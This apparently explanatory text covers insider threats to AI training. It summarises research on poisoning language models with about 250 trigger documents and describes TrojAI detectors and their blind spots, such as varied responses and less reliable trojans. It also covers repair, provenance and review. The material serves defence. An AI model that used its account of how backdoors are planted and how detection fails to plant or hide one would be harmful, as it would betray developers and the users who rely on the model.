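Alerts could have limited Wang's deletion with the least effort. He deleted 89 terabytes in about 17 hours, so at a steady pace, an alarm set to go off after one terabyte would have sounded within about 12 minutes. But he started the command late in the afternoon, and an alarm is little use if nobody is there to respond. A safer design pauses a very large deletion until a second person approves it, or keeps deleted files for several days before erasing them. Either would somewhat inconvenience honest employees who delete data in bulk during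 a migration.

A threshold of this kind would probably have missed Tian. By his own count he stopped only five jobs, and training jobs often fail anyway because of faulty code or hardware. To catch him, the team would have needed to ask why one intern's jobs kept failing when other people's did not. A log of which account stopped each job would have made that much easier, provided that interns could not edit it.

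## Planting a trojan from inside, and the chance of finding it

People noticed the interference at ByteDance and the deletion in Beijing because jobs stopped and files disappeared. A trojan produces no such signs, because the training run finishes normally and the model behaves well until it encounters the trigger. A developer therefore needs to know how much an insider would have to change and how likely an inspection is to find it.

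### How many documents it takes

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran what was then the largest experiment on poisoning a language model's initial training (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a harmless behaviour, in which the model would write normally until the trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

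The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. Half of the 72 models, all from the two smaller sizes, were trained on either half or twice the standard amount. The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds roughly to a blind choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They tested each model on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

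The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard dataset, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the trojan worked no better in that model. In Anthropic's charts it appears to have worked slightly worse, raising perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest.

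In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1 per cent would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked, and the pattern was similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A small fine-tuning dataset is therefore less of a weakness than it seems, even though a hundred bad examples make up a larger share of it.

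### What the study leaves open

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and measure. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had more difficulty with trojans that insert flaws into code or bypass safety rules, and says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for those. The trojan in the fine-tuning test did bypass safety rules, but the researchers planted it in the last stage of training, so no later training could weaken it.

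Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trojan from initial training would survive the safety training that follows in a commercial model. They separately taught a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. Other evidence is mixed. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which poisoning 0.1 per cent of the initial data had measurable effects after safety training for three of four behaviours. The exception, bypassing safety rules, is probably the most important of the four. They also describe "sleeper agents", models whose trojans survived safety training, especially in the largest models tested, though the researchers had not planted those trojans during initial training.

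It is also uncertain whether the result holds at larger scales. Thirteen billion parameters is small for a commercial model, and many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The result did hold when the study doubled the data for its two smaller model sizes, which makes a constant number plausible for somewhat larger datasets, but the largest commercial models are far beyond the scale tested.

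### What is different for an insider

The attacker in the study can change a fixed number of training examples, as an outsider might by publishing web pages that the developer may collect. Anthropic argues that such attackers' main difficulty is getting their material into the dataset, not producing enough of it. An employee who can write to the dataset doesn't have that difficulty. The finding therefore matters more for assessing the threat from outsiders than from insiders, who could perhaps add 2,500 documents almost as easily as 250.

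Contractors are an intermediate case. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. They say the practicality of this attack is less well studied than that of poisoning the web. An insider with access to the training code, which even an intern had at ByteDance, may not need to touch the data.

It is hard to find 250 poisoned documents by randomly sampling a large dataset. If the clean documents were as long on average as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset would hold about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing any of the poisoned ones.

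### Looking for oddities in the weights

If nobody catches the poisoned data, the developer can still inspect the finished model. Teams in TrojAI, the US research programme on detecting trojans, relied mainly on two methods. The quicker one, weight analysis, examines the model's numbers without running it:

1. The inspector collects many models of a similar kind, some clean and some with known trojans.
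2. A program reduces each model's weights to summary figures, such as the average, the largest value and the spread in each layer.
3. A second program learns which combinations of figures distinguish the two groups.
4. The inspector computes the same figures for the suspect model and gets a score for how likely it is to contain a trojan.

This can work because a trojan requires a network to behave unusually. For example, a trojan might make an image classifier label almost any picture "cat" when the trigger is present. According to Reese and colleagues, one team found that such a trojan can leave unusually large positive weights leading to the target category in the final layer. A simple statistical test for outliers can then identify that category.

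TrojAI scored detectors mainly by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One team's weight analysis reached 0.99 in two rounds on models that detect malware and 0.95 in a language round, but only 0.75 on models that locate objects in pictures and 0.72 in a third malware round.

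Trojans were harder to detect in larger models, where they can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. The method also needs a good collection of comparable models, which a developer may not have for its newest and largest model. An investigator also cannot tell from a high score what the trojan does or what triggers it.

### Searching backwards for the trigger

Trigger inversion produces more useful evidence, because it tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. For an image classifier, the search goes roughly as follows:

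1. The inspector takes some clean pictures and picks a category that a trojan might aim for, such as "cat".
2. A program adds a patch to the pictures and calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the model's confidence in "cat".
3. It changes the patch in the direction that raises this confidence, while keeping the patch small, and repeats the step many times.
4. The inspector repeats the search for other categories and tests the resulting patches on fresh pictures. A small patch that turns nearly everything into a cat suggests a trojan.

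Trying every category is slow, but one team reduced scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent by concentrating on the categories where the patch was shrinking fastest. Models that locate objects are even harder to scan because every box in a picture is a possible target. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model in a TrojAI round that allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes early.

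Reese and colleagues report inversion results for three teams across 17 rounds. The best score in each round was usually above 0.9. In the object-location round, inversion reached 0.93, compared with 0.75 for weight analysis. The skill of the team also mattered. In one image round from February 2021, the three teams scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

Both kinds of detector also tended to work best on the round they were built for. When evaluators ran image detectors on models from neighbouring rounds, several that had done well on their own round did poorly. An insider has no reason to plant the kind of trojan that a detector was developed to find.

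### Perfect scores on language models

Text is harder to search than pictures because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Some teams worked around this by having a program search weighted mixtures of words and gradually narrow each mixture to one word.

For large language models, the Purdue team looked for the trojan's response instead of its trigger. Its program, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the response and checks what the model writes next across many ordinary prompts. If the same continuation keeps appearing with very high probability, the model has probably memorised it as the output of a trojan. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the April 2024 round. SRI International, a research institute, also scored 1.00 by looking for text that the model had memorised unusually strongly.

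These scores are less reassuring than they look. The round included only trojans that worked more than 95 per cent of the time, and each had a fixed response. An insider could want a trojan whose response varies, such as code with a different flaw each time, which would leave no single memorised sentence for a detector to find.

Evaluators later tested the top four detectors, which had all scored perfectly, on models whose trojans worked less reliably. Their results varied widely, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. The test used only 12 models, so the exact scores are imprecise, but the drop from perfect scores is hard to dismiss. In an earlier question-answering round, less reliable trojans had made much less difference, and the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05. An attacker who can try again may still find a trojan useful even if it works only some of the time.

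Reese and colleagues themselves call large language models a "security crisis" and say that the range of possible inputs makes traditional detection infeasible. The perfect scores do not contradict this, because the programme did not test the much larger models that leading companies now sell.

### Trojans that nobody planted

Detectors also find triggers in clean models. A model that has mostly seen cows in fields may treat grass as evidence of a cow, so a patch of grass can work like a trigger even though nobody put it there. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". An outsider who discovers one can exploit it.

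Evaluators found that one clean image classifier performed very differently on pictures of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 in the morning than on those taken at other times. They had searched many time windows and reported the most extreme, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Still, the difference was far too large for that search alone to explain.

One TrojAI tool, Ex-Ray, tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It identifies which of the model's internal features distinguish two categories, such as cows and horses. A reconstructed trigger that uses mostly those features is probably an exaggerated version of a real difference between the animals, while one that relies on unrelated features was more likely planted. Adding this check to one existing scanner improved its accuracy by 17 to 41 per cent.

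As with the haulage firm's logo on the dented parcels, a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if trojans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If 100 out of 100,000 models have trojans, it flags 90 of those 100 and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 per cent, are real.

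The same detector is far more informative when there is already reason for suspicion:

| Share of models with a trojan | Trojans caught per 100,000 models | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

The first row resembles TrojAI's tests, in which about half the models had trojans. AUC does not depend on that proportion, but the chance that a flagged model actually has a trojan does. Nobody knows the true rate in commercial models, so the 1 in 1,000 here is an assumption.

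A company that scans every model it makes should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for accusing someone. An alarm deserves more weight if logs show that an employee altered a dataset without permission, because a trojan was already more likely before the scan. A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. The TrojAI evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of a single team. However, the same natural trojan may still fool two detectors.

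### Removing a trojan

Once a developer has found a trojan, the obvious step is to remove it and keep the model. TrojAI's teams tried retraining on clean data, deleting suspicious parts of the network and filtering the inputs. The programme scored each repair by "fidelity", which multiplies two fractions: the proportion of the trojan's success that the repair eliminated, and the proportion of the model's normal ability that remained. If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 96 to 24 per cent, it eliminates three-quarters of the trojan's success. If accuracy also falls from 80 to 76 per cent, the model keeps 95 per cent of its ability, and fidelity is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71.

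SRI International reached at least 0.94 for image classifiers with a system that compares the network's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures and corrects the answer. SRI trained it on 288 similar networks, half of them trojaned. Few developers have such a collection.

Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard scored 0.52, and triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time on average in the models it repaired. Another entry got this down to about 40 per cent, but its models then scored 25 per cent on MMLU, a four-choice general-knowledge test, which is no better than random guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

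### What a developer can check that a buyer cannot

Unlike TrojAI's inspectors, a developer who suspects an insider can examine the data, code and logs as well as the finished model. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's provenance, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. Sackley similarly argues in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, a University of Southampton blog post, that organisations have concentrated on auditing a model's behaviour and largely ignored the data and code that feed it. The argument is persuasive for trojans, because an audit of behaviour will miss a trojan unless the audit's inputs happen to include the trigger.

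A provenance record is most useful if the system writes it automatically and the people who edit the data cannot edit the record. The developer can then list everything a suspected employee touched, instead of searching 155 million documents.

Digital signatures protect files after someone has approved them. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one label in the dataset. The approver signs the hash with a secret key. Before training starts, the system recomputes the hash, checks it against the signature, and stops if they do not match. The same check on each checkpoint would reveal any edits to the saved weights between sessions.

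A signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the contents were sound. If a labeller marks 500 dented parcels as undamaged before the dataset is signed, the signature will still be valid. An insider who holds the signing key can also approve their own tampering.

That is why a second person must approve a change to the data, code or settings before it takes effect. Software companies commonly require this for code, and the same rule can cover datasets. The small number of poisoned documents then helps the defender, because 250 new documents are few enough for a colleague to read. Review helps less when a routine addition contains a million documents and the reviewer has to sample again. Reviewers also get tired, trust their friends and can miss a harmful setting that looks like an ordinary choice. For important datasets, the second person could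 rebuild the files from the original sources with the recorded code and compare the hashes, which would reveal any change missing from the record.

Good records also let the developer avoid having to remove a trojan from finished weights. The developer can instead return to the last checkpoint from before the tampering, take out the suspect data and train again. This discards all the training done since that checkpoint, and it works only if the records correctly show when the tampering began.

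### Refreshing the machine

Reese and colleagues argue that the frequent refreshing in Apple's Private Cloud Compute could limit an insider's chance to embed a persistent backdoor. This is true of changes made on a server after the model is approved. Suppose a company rebuilds its servers every night from an approved copy of the model. If an engineer swaps the model on one server at noon, the rebuild will remove the change by morning. But if the engineer poisoned the training data months earlier, the trojan is already in the approved copy, and every rebuild will load it again. A signature on that copy would not help either, because the trojan was already in the model when the company signed it.

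Refreshing is also harder to apply to training than to a finished model. The refreshed machine must reload the latest checkpoint, or the company loses its training progress, and that checkpoint includes whatever the model has learned from poisoned data. Apple's other principle, giving people access only to what their jobs require, is more useful here because it reduces the number of employees who can alter the training data.
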